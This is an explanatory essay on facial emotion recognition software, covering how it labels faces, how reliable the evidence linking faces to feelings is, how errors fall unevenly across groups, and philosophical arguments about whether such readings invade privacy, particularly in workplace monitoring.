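# Privacy and ethical objections to facial emotion recognition at work and in consumer products

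## What facial emotion recognition does and the words used for it

Facial emotion recognition software estimates what a person feels from an image or video of their face. It is one kind of emotion AI, a term that also covers systems that use voice, heart rate or written words. Employers have used it on job applicants and staff, and advertisers have used it on test audiences. Legislators have started to ban it in some settings. The European Union's ban on emotion recognition at work has applied since February 2025, and California's governor signed one in September 2026.

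### From a video frame to a label

A technology company's office in China is an unusually well-documented example. From November 2021 to May 2024, the company ran a wellbeing monitoring programme on one of its research teams there. Four ceiling cameras covered an open-plan room of about 60 desks and streamed video to a single server in the building (Sun, 2025, *WELD*).

In a frame from one of those cameras, a face detector drew a box around each face and attached a confidence score. Another program matched the face to a known employee. A commercial classifier then converted the cropped face into seven probabilities, one each for happy, sad, angry, afraid, disgusted, surprised and neutral. To save computing power, the server processed each face at most once every ten seconds. Because people were often away from their desks, the system produced about 14 readings per person per hour.

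Many systems measure the face after detecting it and before labeling its emotion. *OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes a free toolkit that does this in real time on webcam video. The toolkit finds and straightens the face, then locates landmarks, which are fixed points such as the corners of the eyes and the edges of the lips. The standard training sets mark 68 or 98 of them. The toolkit combines the landmarks' coordinates with a more general numerical summary of the face. It uses both to estimate where the person is looking and which facial muscles have moved, and to assign one of eight emotion labels.

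The standard vocabulary for facial muscle movements is the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It breaks every visible facial movement into "action units", a little more than 40 by the count in Paul Ekman Group's *The History of the Facial Action Coding System (FACS)*. AU4 lowers the brow, AU6 raises the cheek and AU12 pulls the lip corners. An action unit describes a movement and leaves any inference about emotion "to a later stage of analysis", as IEEE's *Action units* puts it.

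That later stage needs a rule, and *AffectNet* (Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor, 2017) gives two examples. One scheme treats AU6 plus AU12 as a sign of happiness, and another labels a face "happily surprised" if it shows AUs 1, 2, 12 and 25. Newer classifiers tend to skip explicit rules. OpenFace 3.0 computes emotion labels from the same description of the face as the action units, not from the action units themselves, and the training examples alone determine which faces get which emotion word. So when a product displays action units next to an emotion, they may not be evidence for that emotion.

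In its last step, the classifier computes a raw score for every emotion on a fixed list, then rescales the scores so that they add up to one. (The usual formula, softmax, raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total.) Researchers at Georgia Tech, who built a demonstration system for public workshops in 2025, showed the result for one face: 82.35% surprise, 11.42% disgust, 6.1% neutral and 0.13% happy. The 82.35% is the share of the classifier's confidence assigned to surprise, not an amount of surprise. The classifier divides its confidence among the listed emotions even when the person feels something that isn't on the list, such as boredom or homesickness.

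Many systems also report valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the state is) and arousal (how agitated or calm it is), two numbers that don't depend on emotion words. *Datasets for Valence and Arousal Inference* (Schneider, Pavlitska and colleagues, 2025) points out that anger and excitement are both high in arousal but differ in valence. The commercial program FaceReader gives percentages for six emotions along with valence and arousal for each frame. Its output also includes heart rate and "personality characteristics", according to *Overconfident, but angry at least*, a study that used it.

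In Sun's office, the pipeline turned the numbers into hourly, daily and weekly averages for each person, the sort of figure a manager's dashboard displays, and the company's notice to staff listed internal management among the possible uses. In other cases, the reading triggers a product's next action without involving a manager. The engineer Rosalind Picard imagined an early example, a computer piano teacher that watches the pupil's face. It offers harder exercises if the pupil is pleased and playing well, and slows down if it detects frustration and a lot of mistakes. An emotion-responsive product is a device or service that changes what it does in this way.

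### Where the training labels come from

A classifier learns from faces that somebody has already labelled, so whoever did the labelling settles what "angry" means in the output.

For early collections, volunteers and actors posed expressions in a laboratory, and the label was the emotion researchers had told them to portray. This gives clean data, but Mollahosseini and colleagues cite studies in which posed expressions differed from spontaneous ones in configuration, intensity and timing. They built their own collection, AffectNet, by entering 1,250 emotion-related search terms in six languages into three search engines. They gathered more than a million pictures of faces and had twelve annotators label about 450,000 of them. For 36,000 pictures, they collected labels from two annotators, who agreed 60.7% of the time. Hu and colleagues trained the emotion output of OpenFace 3.0 on AffectNet,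 so when the toolkit outputs "sad", it is in effect predicting what one of those annotators would have called the picture.

Video collections often label emotions by vote. In DFEW, one such collection, ten annotators choose an emotion for each clip and the majority choice becomes the label. *When Models Disagree with the Majority* (Pandey, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2026) uses 11,697 of these clips, each with at least six votes for one emotion. All ten annotators agreed on 3,114 of them, or about 27%. A clip with six votes for neutral and four for sad is labeled neutral in the benchmark, so a model that outputs "sad" gets no credit. Pandey and colleagues note that the votes record how the annotators perceived the expression, and that what the person felt "remains unknown".

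Hardly any of the large datasets include people's own reports of what they felt. Schneider and colleagues reviewed 25 datasets with valence and arousal labels and found that 13 used only outside observers, six used only self-reports, and six used both. Most of the 12 datasets with self-reports are recordings of between 15 and 80 people. The web collections run to hundreds of thousands of images but can't include self-reports, because their creators can't ask the people pictured how they felt. Self-reports have faults too, since people exaggerate, hold back and misremember. But most of this software is trained to reproduce observers' opinions, and how well those opinions match feelings is a separate empirical question.

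### General models that do the same job

Until recently, facial emotion recognition required buying or training a dedicated classifier. General multimodal models, the kind behind chatbots that accept pictures, can now do the task from a written instruction. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave 20 such models 11,072 face images, with the candidate emotions listed in the prompt. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched the reference label 61.55% of the time, compared with about 13% for random guessing. GPT-5 matched only 23%, largely because it defaulted to "neutral" when pictures were blurry. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

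Scores like these may also understate what the models can do. Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, used 2,500 computer-generated portraits that four psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions. They asked each model a yes/no question about each emotion ("Does this face express X?") and recorded the probability it assigned to "yes". On the five emotions where the experts were most consistent, eleven freely downloadable models reached an average agreement of 0.553 with an individual expert, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between two experts was 0.468. When the same models wrote their ratings as text, their average fell to 0.425.

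None of the eleven was specially trained for this. Such training can still help, as in tests by Pandey and colleagues, where fine-tuning raised one general model's agreement with the majority label on video clips from 58% to 75%. But the basic ability to recognize facial emotion now comes with software that firms buy for other reasons.

### A short history

When Ekman began to study facial expression in 1965, psychologists thought the face a poor and culture-bound source of information, as he recalled in *Facial Expression and Emotion* (1993). He and Friesen asked people in several literate cultures to match emotion words to facial expressions and found high agreement. They then extended the result to a preliterate group in New Guinea, whose members could not have learned the expressions' meanings from films or magazines. Ekman attributed the remaining differences to "display rules", local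 norms about who may show which emotion to whom.

This research gave software its usual list of "basic emotions": happiness, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise. In 1993, Ekman himself counted distinctive universal expressions only for anger, fear, disgust, sadness and enjoyment, and called the evidence for contempt, surprise and interest "far less certain". Surprise and contempt are both labels in AffectNet.

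Scoring action units by hand takes 50 to 60 minutes for each minute of video, which was an obvious reason to automate it. The broader ambition came from Picard, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whose 1995 technical report *Affective Computing* gave that name to computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". The piano teacher example comes from the same report. In a 2010 retrospective, also titled *Affective Computing*, Picard recalled that a journal rejected the paper and that a reviewer suggested it would suit an in-flight magazine.

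In 2009 Picard and Rana el Kaliouby founded Affectiva as a spinoff of the MIT Media Lab. By 2014 it was selling companies such as Kellogg and Unilever software that gauged reactions to advertisements, MIT News reported. Its rival Emotient, which grew out of the University of California, San Diego, also sold mainly to advertisers, though one retailer used its software to monitor shoppers' faces in store aisles, according to iClarified's *Apple Buys Emotient, a Startup That Uses AI to Read Facial Expressions* (2016). Apple bought Emotient in January 2016 without explaining its plans. In 2021 Smart Eye, a Swedish supplier of driver monitoring systems, paid $73.5 million for Affectiva, according to Korosec's *Emotion-detection software startup Affectiva acquired for $73.5M*.

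### Four things it is confused with

Face recognition identifies who someone is. It has its own datasets and benchmarks, and Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) found in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* that general models still lag behind specialised ones at the task. Emotion recognition can work without identifying anyone, so a shop camera can assign a mood to a customer it can't identify. The two techniques are easy to confuse because they share parts and often run together. OpenFace 3.0 reuses a network that first learned to recognise faces, and the system in Sun's office needed identity matching to put each emotion reading in the right employee's record.

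Expression detection identifies visible facial movements without inferring emotion. For example, a camera can take a picture when it detects a smile without assessing whether anyone is happy. But a vendor can present the same result as an emotion just by changing the on-screen label from "smiling" to "happy" and leaving the detection code unchanged.

Most driver monitoring detects fatigue, usually by tracking the eyelids and the direction of gaze. Fatigue is a bodily state, and most people wouldn't call it an emotion, but researchers don't always separate the two. The 40 "emotion" categories that Hallmen and colleagues worked with include fatigue, and Schneider and colleagues mention driver fatigue under the heading of driver emotions.

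Sentiment analysis classifies text, such as a product review or a staff survey, as positive or negative. It counts as emotion AI when it is used to infer what the writer feels. *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (Inoshita, 2026) applies that term to the analysis of text, faces, speech, bodily signals and the rhythm of a conversation. People choose what they write but have much less control over their faces, so an objection to face reading may not apply to text.

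### Where it is used, and the objections

Hiring software scores applicants' faces in video interviews. Call centres mostly analyse the voice, to flag angry customers or flat-sounding agents. Meeting software estimates from webcam images whether participants are attentive or in a good mood. Cabin cameras in vehicles monitor for signs of anger or distress as well as drowsiness. Shops and advertisers record people's facial reactions to a shelf display or a commercial. Phones, wearables and companion robots can use an emotion reading to adjust what they say or offer.

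Critics object to these uses on six grounds. They argue that the software is unreliable, because a face is weak evidence of what someone feels. Even a correct reading may invade privacy, since it exposes something the person had not chosen to tell anyone. Consent often doesn't solve this, because an employee or applicant who refuses may be penalized. Critics also object on grounds of dignity, since people should not have to manage their faces for a machine or have its reading override what they say they feel. The errors may fall more often on some groups than on others. Finally, a company whose product detects that a user is lonely or frightened can choose that moment to sell them something.

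## How well software can tell what a person feels

The simplest objection to facial emotion recognition is that it doesn't work. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Employers and companies make decisions about people using emotions that software has inferred from their faces.
2. Those decisions are justified only if there is a reliable link between a person's face and what they feel.
3. The link is weak.
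4. So the decisions are unfounded.

Some workers fear that emotion recognition software will misjudge them, and European legislators raised a similar concern in a recital to the AI Act, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the law. Whether this objection holds depends on how weak the link is between facial expressions and feelings, which psychologists dispute, and on how strong the link needs to be, which varies with the decision. An advertiser comparing two commercials across a thousand viewers can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in deciding whether to dismiss an employee.

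### How often faces match feelings

Critics usually start from *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a long review of the psychological evidence by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019). The researchers examined what they called the common view, that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a recognisable face. They reviewed more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*, to see whether people who feel an emotion usually make the expected face (reliability), whether they make it only then (specificity), and whether the pattern holds across cultures and situations.

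To assess reliability, the review drew on a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier work, that covered 76 studies and 4,487 people. Most were laboratory experiments in which researchers showed participants something meant to stir an emotion and recorded their faces. The expected expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. Barrett and colleagues count 20% to 40% as weak evidence and 70% or more as strong. Barrett told the Association for Psychological Science that people scowl about 25% of the time when angry, while Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* gives 30%. By either figure, angry people usually do something else with their faces, such as cry, smile or widen their eyes.

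An employer who sees a scowl needs to know how likely it is that the person is angry, which depends on how often people scowl when they aren't angry. Most of the studies didn't report this, so Barrett and colleagues list the specificity of adults' spontaneous expressions as unknown. Their examples are discouraging. People also scowl when they concentrate. The "Duchenne smile", which lifts the cheeks as well as the lip corners, has a reputation as the sign of real happiness, but people can fake it. In two field studies, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 winning judo fighters showed it. Whether a fighter was interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy the fighter reported being.

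Barrett and colleagues concluded that it was "premature to use this technology to reach conclusions about what people feel", although people made the expected expressions more often than chance would predict for every emotion except fear.

*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) is the finished version of the meta-analysis. The complete expected expression accompanied the emotion in 13% of cases. Counting partial expressions, such as a lowered brow without the tightened lips, raised the figure to 23%. The correlation between how strongly people felt an emotion and how strongly their faces showed it averaged 0.30, on a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. On this point, the meta-analysis and the 2019 review rest on largely the same experiments, so their findings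 are not fully independent.

Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, accepted these numbers but drew the opposite conclusion. By their comparison, the association is up to 1.5 times as strong as a typical finding in social psychology. It is also stronger than 76% of the results that earlier meta-analyses had reported for social and personality psychology, so dismissing it as no real link would mean dismissing most of those results too.

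I don't think the two readings conflict much.

Although a correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that emotions affect faces, it is a poor basis for judging what one person feels. If measurements of expression and emotion follow bell curves and correlate at 0.30, someone whose expression is stronger than average has about a 60% chance of feeling the emotion more strongly than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

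A better defense of the software is that these studies looked only for the textbook faces. A classifier can learn any pattern in its training data, including small movements that no psychologist has listed. Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, used a neural network to measure how 16 kinds of facial expression went with contexts such as weddings and sporting competitions in everyday video. They analyzed six million public video clips from 144 countries, according to Google Research's *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (2021). Each expression had its own typical contexts, and these associations were 70% preserved across 12 world regions.

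That 70% measures how much the regions resemble each other, not the rate of correct readings. The study compared expressions with social situations, not with what the people in the clips felt. ZME Science reported that English-speaking raters in India tagged the network's training data, so the expression categories came from one group of people.

*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) addresses the question more directly because it compares people's facial movements with what they reported feeling. It analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions, from North America, Europe and Japan, and found that facial movements predicted at least 12 distinct dimensions of experience. This is good evidence that faces carry information about feelings beyond the six textbook expressions. But individuals differed greatly, so a pattern that holds across the whole sample can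 still be a poor guide to what one employee feels.

### What the accuracy figures measure

The same commercial program can score 99% on one test and 15% on another. Some of the difference comes from how easy the pictures are, and some from what researchers count as the right answer, which may be the emotion an actor was told to show, the emotion observers perceived, or the emotion the person reported. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that research on faces has long treated these as the same. How observers respond to the look of a face is a separate question from whether they correctly infer the feeling behind it. Posed pictures can't show whether that inference is correct, because the person posing need not feel anything.

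In *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems*, Salas-Cáceres, Lorenzo-Navarro and colleagues (2026) tested version 10 of FaceReader on four collections of actors, counting an answer as correct if it matched the intended emotion. On still photographs it was right 96% of the time in a Polish collection and 99% in a Dutch one, close to the manufacturer's own figures. Those photographs are about as easy as the task gets. The Polish collection used only 30 of 120 applicants, and only the pictures whose emotions judges found most intense and pure. On video of actors speaking scripted lines, FaceReader's accuracy fell to 37% in one collection and 15% in the other, where random guessing among the six emotions would score about 17%. The best of the ten other systems, a network trained on AffectNet, scored 60.5% and 48.7%.

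There is some reason to doubt the 15%. On those clips, FaceReader scored 27 out of 100 for happiness, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, while all ten rivals scored above 60. It had done about as well as the others on happiness in the first video collection. Salas-Cáceres and colleagues joined the clips into one long file and later matched the readings back to individual clips, so an error in that process could explain part of the fall. But earlier evaluations that they cite also show large drops. Version 8 of FaceReader scored 97% on standardised photographs but 31% on uncontrolled ones, and eight commercial programs scored between 48% and 62% on 937 videos, some of which showed spontaneous expressions.

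Even professional actors' expressions are less uniform than those in the easy collections. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021), actors posed for photographs in response to detailed scenarios covering 13 emotions. Only fear, happiness and surprise produced moderately consistent expressions. FaceReader can also go wrong at the more modest task of detecting expressions, before it assigns an emotion label. *More than just smiling* (2026) compared its detection of 25 action units with coding by trained people and found acceptable agreement for 10.

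General multimodal models do well when the right answer is what observers agree on. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025) gave GPT-4o the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which the test-taker picks a word for the mental state shown in a photograph of someone's eyes. GPT-4o scored 90%, against a human average of 71%. The photographs are posed, so the score measures agreement with an answer key, not with what the people pictured felt. Gains on one set of faces also don't always carry over to another. Hallmen and colleagues had raised models above expert agreement on computer-generated portraits by using the models' internal probabilities instead of their written answers. On 2,052 photographs of 171 real people posing six expressions, the same method added only three percentage points on average. Newer models would probably match observers even better.

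In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026) studied a setting closer to a workplace, using 36 videos of people making a wooden bird feeder while a robot fetched parts. Sixty online annotators described the people's emotions in their own words. The researchers compared these descriptions with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash and with the output of an older system, a facial emotion classifier joined to an object detector. They used cosine similarity, which compares numerical summaries of two texts and reaches 1 when the summaries point in the same direction.

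Gemini scored 0.86 and the older system 0.77. The older system produced strings like "neutral person, scissors, chair", so even a nearly empty description can get a score that looks good. Most of Gemini's advantage came from describing the scene. When Hong and colleagues restricted both systems to a single emotion word, the scores were 0.81 and 0.80, and the difference was not statistically significant.

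The two systems also erred in opposite directions. On a scale from negative to positive wording, the older system's output averaged 0.43 below the observers' descriptions, partly because it gave negative labels to people who looked focused or content. Gemini's output averaged 0.58 above them. Perfect agreement would be zero, so Gemini may overstate good moods at least as much as the older system understates them, although Hong and colleagues count Gemini's result as good alignment.

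Comparisons with people's own reports are less favourable. In a second experiment, Hong and colleagues had a robot deliver materials to 40 participants and programmed it to stop too far away on some runs. Gemini's descriptions matched the participants' self-reports at 0.69, compared with 0.86 for the observers in the first experiment. The numbers aren't strictly comparable because the people and texts were different, but critics would expect a drop.

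*Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* (2026) compared automated facial scores with viewers' own ratings as they watched videos meant to cause joy or sadness. The scores tracked self-rated joy closely in both sexes, but did not correlate significantly with self-rated sadness in any group. The study suggests that sad expressions are faint when people passively watch a screen, which is plausible. If so, the software may also miss sadness in office workers, many of whom spend the day looking at a screen. In *Visual Harmony and Complexity Shape Subjective Judgments More than Detectable Overt Attention* (2026), 40 people rated how pleasant they found a series of images. The "happy" scores from facial coding had essentially no relation to the ratings (a correlation of −0.08), probably because mild pictures don't change people's expressions much.

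Open joy seems to be the easy case. Quiet distress, which a wellbeing programme would most want to find, looks much harder.

### From an accuracy figure to a list of names

Even a tool much better than these can produce mostly false alarms if it is used to detect something rare. Suppose a company has 200 employees, of whom 10 are distressed, and its tool flags 80% of the distressed employees and 10% of the rest. The tool would correctly flag 8 people, miss 2, and wrongly flag 19 (10% of 190). Of the 27 names the manager receives, about 30% would be right.

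In general, suppose a share *p* of people are distressed, the tool catches a share *s* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of everyone else. The share of flags that are right is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With the numbers above, the share of flags that are correct is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or 29.6%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 5% would still leave fewer than half the flags correct, while cutting it to 1% would raise the share to about 80%. With the original false alarm rate, if the tool caught only 22% of distressed people, the rate at which the expected faces appeared in the studies that Barrett and colleagues reviewed, the list would have about two correct names and 19 wrong ones.

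The original tool classifies 179 of the 200 employees correctly, so a vendor could truthfully describe it as 89.5% accurate. However, a tool that never flagged anyone would be 95% accurate.

If the tool ran once a day and its errors were random, it would flag nearly nine in ten of the calm employees at least once in 20 working days. In practice, the errors probably wouldn't be random, and the tool would repeatedly flag the same people, such as those whose resting face looks like a scowl.

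How much this matters depends on what the company does with the list. If a flag leads to a friendly question, 19 unnecessary questions do little harm. Participants in the robot experiment by Hong and colleagues preferred a robot that adapted its apology to their inferred emotion, even though the inferences only loosely matched the emotions they reported. If a flag goes into a personnel file, most of the entries will be false. The objection is also weaker for averages over large groups, because random errors tend to cancel out, though errors that repeatedly affect the same kinds of people do not.

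### Whose faces the software misreads

The best-known study of unequal error, Lauren Rhue's *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), is now mostly of historical interest. Rhue ran two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, on photographs of about 400 professional basketball players. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players, even after Rhue accounted for how much they were smiling. Microsoft's service rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, though the gap closed as smiles widened. Rhue had no record of what the players felt, so the study shows that the services rated similar expressions differently by race, but not which ratings were wrong.

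Accuracy also varies with age. In *Age Bias in Emotion Detection*, Kim, Bryant and colleagues (2021) tested four commercial systems on photographs of young, middle-aged and older adults. All four did best on the young and worst on the old, and their performance differed little or not at all between men and women.

More recent tests hint that accuracy may vary with race, but none isolates its effect. Salas-Cáceres and colleagues used a Polish collection with only white actors, a Dutch one in which everyone was born in the Netherlands, and two video sets, one of them mostly white. The systems did worst on the other video set, which has a deliberately balanced cast. That set also has lower-resolution video and milder expressions, so the low scores can't be attributed to the cast. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* found that GPT-4o scored 83% on a multiracial version of the eyes test and 90%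 on the original, but the two versions use different pictures.

Most of the evidence on culture concerns how people, rather than software, read faces. *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* (2026) notes that people in East Asian cultures often recognise the standard expressions of fear, surprise, anger and disgust less accurately than people in Western cultures do. A broad smile, which Western viewers associate with competence, can suggest naivety or incompetence elsewhere.

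The classic evidence for universal expressions is also more uneven than its reputation suggests. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (2026) recounts that Ekman also had members of the New Guinea group pose emotions, which Americans then recognised "with high accuracy". Barrett and colleagues put that accuracy at 73% for happiness and 68% for sadness, but 27% for surprise and 18% for fear. The Americans had six words to choose from, so guessing would give about 17%. Trobriand Islanders, also from Papua New Guinea, read the wide-eyed "fear" face as a threat.

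Software inherits these problems when annotators from one culture label faces from another. It may also rely on shortcuts. *Reading Smiles* (2025) examines whether general models use proxies such as visible teeth to assign an emotion. A model that relied on teeth would do badly with people who smile with their mouths closed.

Autistic people have a more specific complaint, which is that the software may misread their expressions. *Improving Inclusivity for Emotion Recognition Based on Face Tracking* (Ellenberg and Krug, 2025) cites research finding that autistic people show emotions on their faces less often, and that non-autistic observers judge their expressions to be less accurate and of lower quality. If non-autistic people label the training data, the software learns their misjudgements. Autistic people can try to produce the expected expressions, but this kind of masking is linked to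 exhaustion. Ellenberg and Krug did not measure error rates themselves, so their paper gives good reason to expect the problem but doesn't show how big it is.

Software that infers happiness from raised cheeks and lip corners cannot detect it in people whose facial differences prevent those movements. Someone with facial paralysis may be unable to raise their lip corners, and Parkinson's disease can stiffen the whole face.

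### Would better data fix this?

Better training data would probably fix some of these errors. If a system does badly on older adults because its training data includes few of them, adding more should help. Ellenberg and Krug want datasets with more autistic people, more natural expressions and a wider range of intensities, but they doubt that anyone can ethically collect many examples of natural negative emotions. Researchers can provoke mild distress in consenting volunteers, but people who know a camera is on may behave differently. Volunteers could send in family videos and label their own feelings, though this might not yield enough good material.

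Inoshita also argues that more labels can't remove all the uncertainty. The paper treats an expression's meaning as the distribution of labels that people would give it. Suppose 60% of all possible annotators would call a face angry and 40% would call it focused. Ten annotators would give a rough estimate of that split and a thousand would give a precise one, but people would still disagree about the face. A classifier that labels it "angry" with 95% confidence hasn't resolved that disagreement, and Inoshita's main point is that high confidence is no evidence that it has.

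The argument relies on results from other studies, including one in which the ambiguity of facial expressions didn't decrease as the amount of data grew. Inoshita also accepts that the argument is weak for faces on which nearly everyone agrees. A larger limitation is that it concerns labels given by observers. A developer could instead collect people's own reports of what they feel and train a model on what one particular person's anger looks like.

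This resembles what Barrett and colleagues recommend for research, which is to follow individuals closely across many situations and combine the face with posture, tone of voice, heart activity and a record of the surroundings. They think only a large set of measurements like this is likely to classify emotions reliably and specifically. The bird-feeder experiment fits this view, since Gemini's advantage came mainly from the scene around the person. Ellenberg and Krug's proposal to calibrate the software to each user fits it too.

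Better data might well make the readings more accurate, but the useful data would be about the individual being read: what they are doing, who they are with, how their body is responding and how they said they felt last time. An employer that collected all this would also know much more about its staff.

### Misjudged or exposed

Defenders of the technology can't answer the critics by improving accuracy alone, because a more accurate tool misjudges fewer people but exposes more of those who are distressed. Suppose the company in the invented example replaces its tool with a perfect one. The first tool wrongly flagged 19 people and correctly flagged eight of the ten who were distressed. The perfect one would flag nobody wrongly, but it would give the manager all ten names, including those of any who had decided not to tell anyone at work.

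The dilemma is also a problem for critics whose only objection is that the software is unreliable. They would have to drop that objection once the software became reliable enough, and on some tests of agreement with observers, general models already do better than the average person.

An accurate reading exposes nobody if it goes only to the person it describes and the company keeps no copy. Ellenberg and Krug propose that a system show users how it has interpreted them and let them turn the recognition off. Control over who gets the reading protects the user in this case, and a more accurate classifier wouldn't provide that control. This solution doesn't work for hiring software or a manager's dashboard, because each is meant to give the reading to someone else.

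## What is private about a face that anyone can see

People show their faces all day to colleagues, shop assistants and strangers, most of whom can't help noticing a scowl or a smile. The strongest objection to the claim that facial emotion recognition invades privacy is that if a colleague may notice that someone is upset, it is hard to see what is wrong with a camera that does the same. The reasoning comes from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who argued in 1975 that people waive their right to privacy over a picture if they show it to others, or even if they absent-mindedly leave it where a visitor would have trouble not looking. Rumbold and Wilson (2018) point out in *Privacy Rights and Public Information* that the same logic would cover anything a viewer could infer from the picture, such as how happy the person in it was.

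The helpline charity Samaritans relied on similar reasoning in 2014, when it launched an app called Radar. People who signed up let it scan the public tweets of everyone they followed. It alerted them when someone's tweets suggested distress, but didn't tell the person who had written them. The charity said that because the tweets were public, "user privacy is not an issue". Within days there was a petition against the app, and Samaritans withdrew it for good nine days after launch. The anger suggests that many people see a difference between posting a message and letting software search it for signs of despair, though it doesn't prove that the charity's reasoning was wrong.

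Applied to faces, the privacy argument goes as follows:

1. People have a claim to some control over who learns what they feel.
2. Emotion recognition software gives that information to others, or tries to, when the person hasn't chosen to tell them.
3. People don't give up the claim by showing their faces.
4. So using the software on someone who hasn't agreed to it violates their privacy, unless a weightier reason justifies it.

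Rumbold and Wilson adopt the philosopher Andrei Marmor's view that people have a right to a "reasonable measure of control" over how they present themselves to others. The control can't be total, since nobody can stop others forming impressions of them. Thomson's objection is that people lose even this limited control over anything they let others see.

### Contextual integrity

One answer comes from the theory of contextual integrity, developed by Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech. On this theory, a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting it came from, and "public" and "private" are the wrong categories. The norms depend on the type of information, who it is about, who sends and receives it, and the terms on which it passes between them. A patient may tell a doctor about a drinking problem in confidence. If the doctor tells the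 patient's employer, the information is the same but the recipient and the terms have changed.

The same applies to a face at work. When a colleague in a meeting notices that someone looks upset, that person can see the colleague looking, and both will probably have forgotten about it by the next week. If a ceiling camera sends an "upset" score to a manager, the manager may not have been in the room, the person can't see who is looking, and the score stays on file. So the score can violate privacy even though everyone in the meeting could see the face.

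The theory also helps with a problem that inference creates for privacy law. Many laws give extra protection to sensitive types of data, such as health records. But researchers have reported finding signs of depression in the colours of people's social media photos, which would make ordinary data sensitive. Some scholars have suggested that AI can infer "everything from everything", which would make the categories useless. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) call this conclusion privacy nihilism and say it overestimates what the software can do. They think developers often fit a complicated idea, such as political orientation, to whatever data they can easily get, then treat the resulting pattern as a discovery. They would keep the type of data as one consideration, alongside who is sharing it and for what purpose.

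The theory's weak point is its reliance on norms, which can change. If enough employers install emotion recognition, monitoring may become normal, and there would be no grounds for objecting to it under a theory that treated only departures from the norm as wrong. Nissenbaum therefore also judges the norms themselves by how far they serve the values and purposes of the setting, though employers and staff may disagree about what those are. Roemmich (2025), in *Reshaping Privacy Norms in the Age of Emotion AI*, adds human dignity as a minimum standard.

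### Whether an inference can violate privacy

Rumbold and Wilson answer Thomson more directly. They argue that people can waive a right only on purpose. Someone who absent-mindedly leaves the keys in their car still owns the car. In the same way, people keep their right to privacy over facts they have revealed without meaning to, including facts they didn't know anyone could infer.

Rumbold and Wilson's main example is Annabel, a famous actress who posts her DNA online to promote medical research. She doesn't realise that a specialist could deduce from it that she has a rare genetic disorder, which she wants to keep private. A researcher works it out and tells the newspapers. Thomson's view implies that he hasn't violated any of her rights, because she published the data herself, but Rumbold and Wilson think he has plainly wronged her. By the same reasoning, someone who walks into an office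 means colleagues to see their face, but probably doesn't mean anyone to work out from it that they are depressed.

This view has the awkward consequence that if Annabel met Sherlock Holmes at a party, he would infringe her right just by trying to deduce her condition from her stories. Rumbold and Wilson accept this but add limits. People who can't help drawing an inference have no duty to avoid it, though they may still have a duty not to pass it on. The duty also applies only where there is reason to think the person wants the fact kept private, and other considerations can outweigh it. For example, telling the family that a sister has lost her job may be justified if they can then help her.

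Rumbold and Wilson also exempt judgements of character. Whether someone is wise or modest is for other people to decide, so it isn't private information. That exemption doesn't fit emotions well, because whether someone is grieving doesn't depend on what their colleagues decide. It might fit a score for "engagement" better, and a vendor could exploit the ambiguity.

Their main critic is Mainz (2022), who defends what he calls the Inference Principle in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*. Under this principle, anyone who has obtained information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. Suppose Jones tells his neighbour Tim about his pickup truck, and Tim, a data scientist, knows from a model that owners of that truck usually vote Republican. Under the principle, Tim may infer how Jones votes, even if Jones wants to keep it to himself.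 Mainz compares the principle to Robert Nozick's theory of property, in which a distribution is just if it arose from a just starting point by just steps.

Mainz argues that Rumbold and Wilson's view would make some thoughts rights violations, which most theorists reject, and that it would also demand too much. If Tim knew in advance that he couldn't stop himself making the inference, he would have to look away from the truck, or put his fingers in his ears when Jones talked about it. Mainz accepts that a company can do wrong with what it infers, for example by manipulating voters, but attributes that wrong to how the company uses the inference, not to the inference itself.

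These are good objections to a rule for people who read each other's faces, but much weaker objections to a rule for employers. A manager can't easily stop noticing scowls, but a company can avoid emotion recognition by not buying it. A rule against the software wouldn't police anyone's thoughts either, because the software's output is a record or a trigger for some action.

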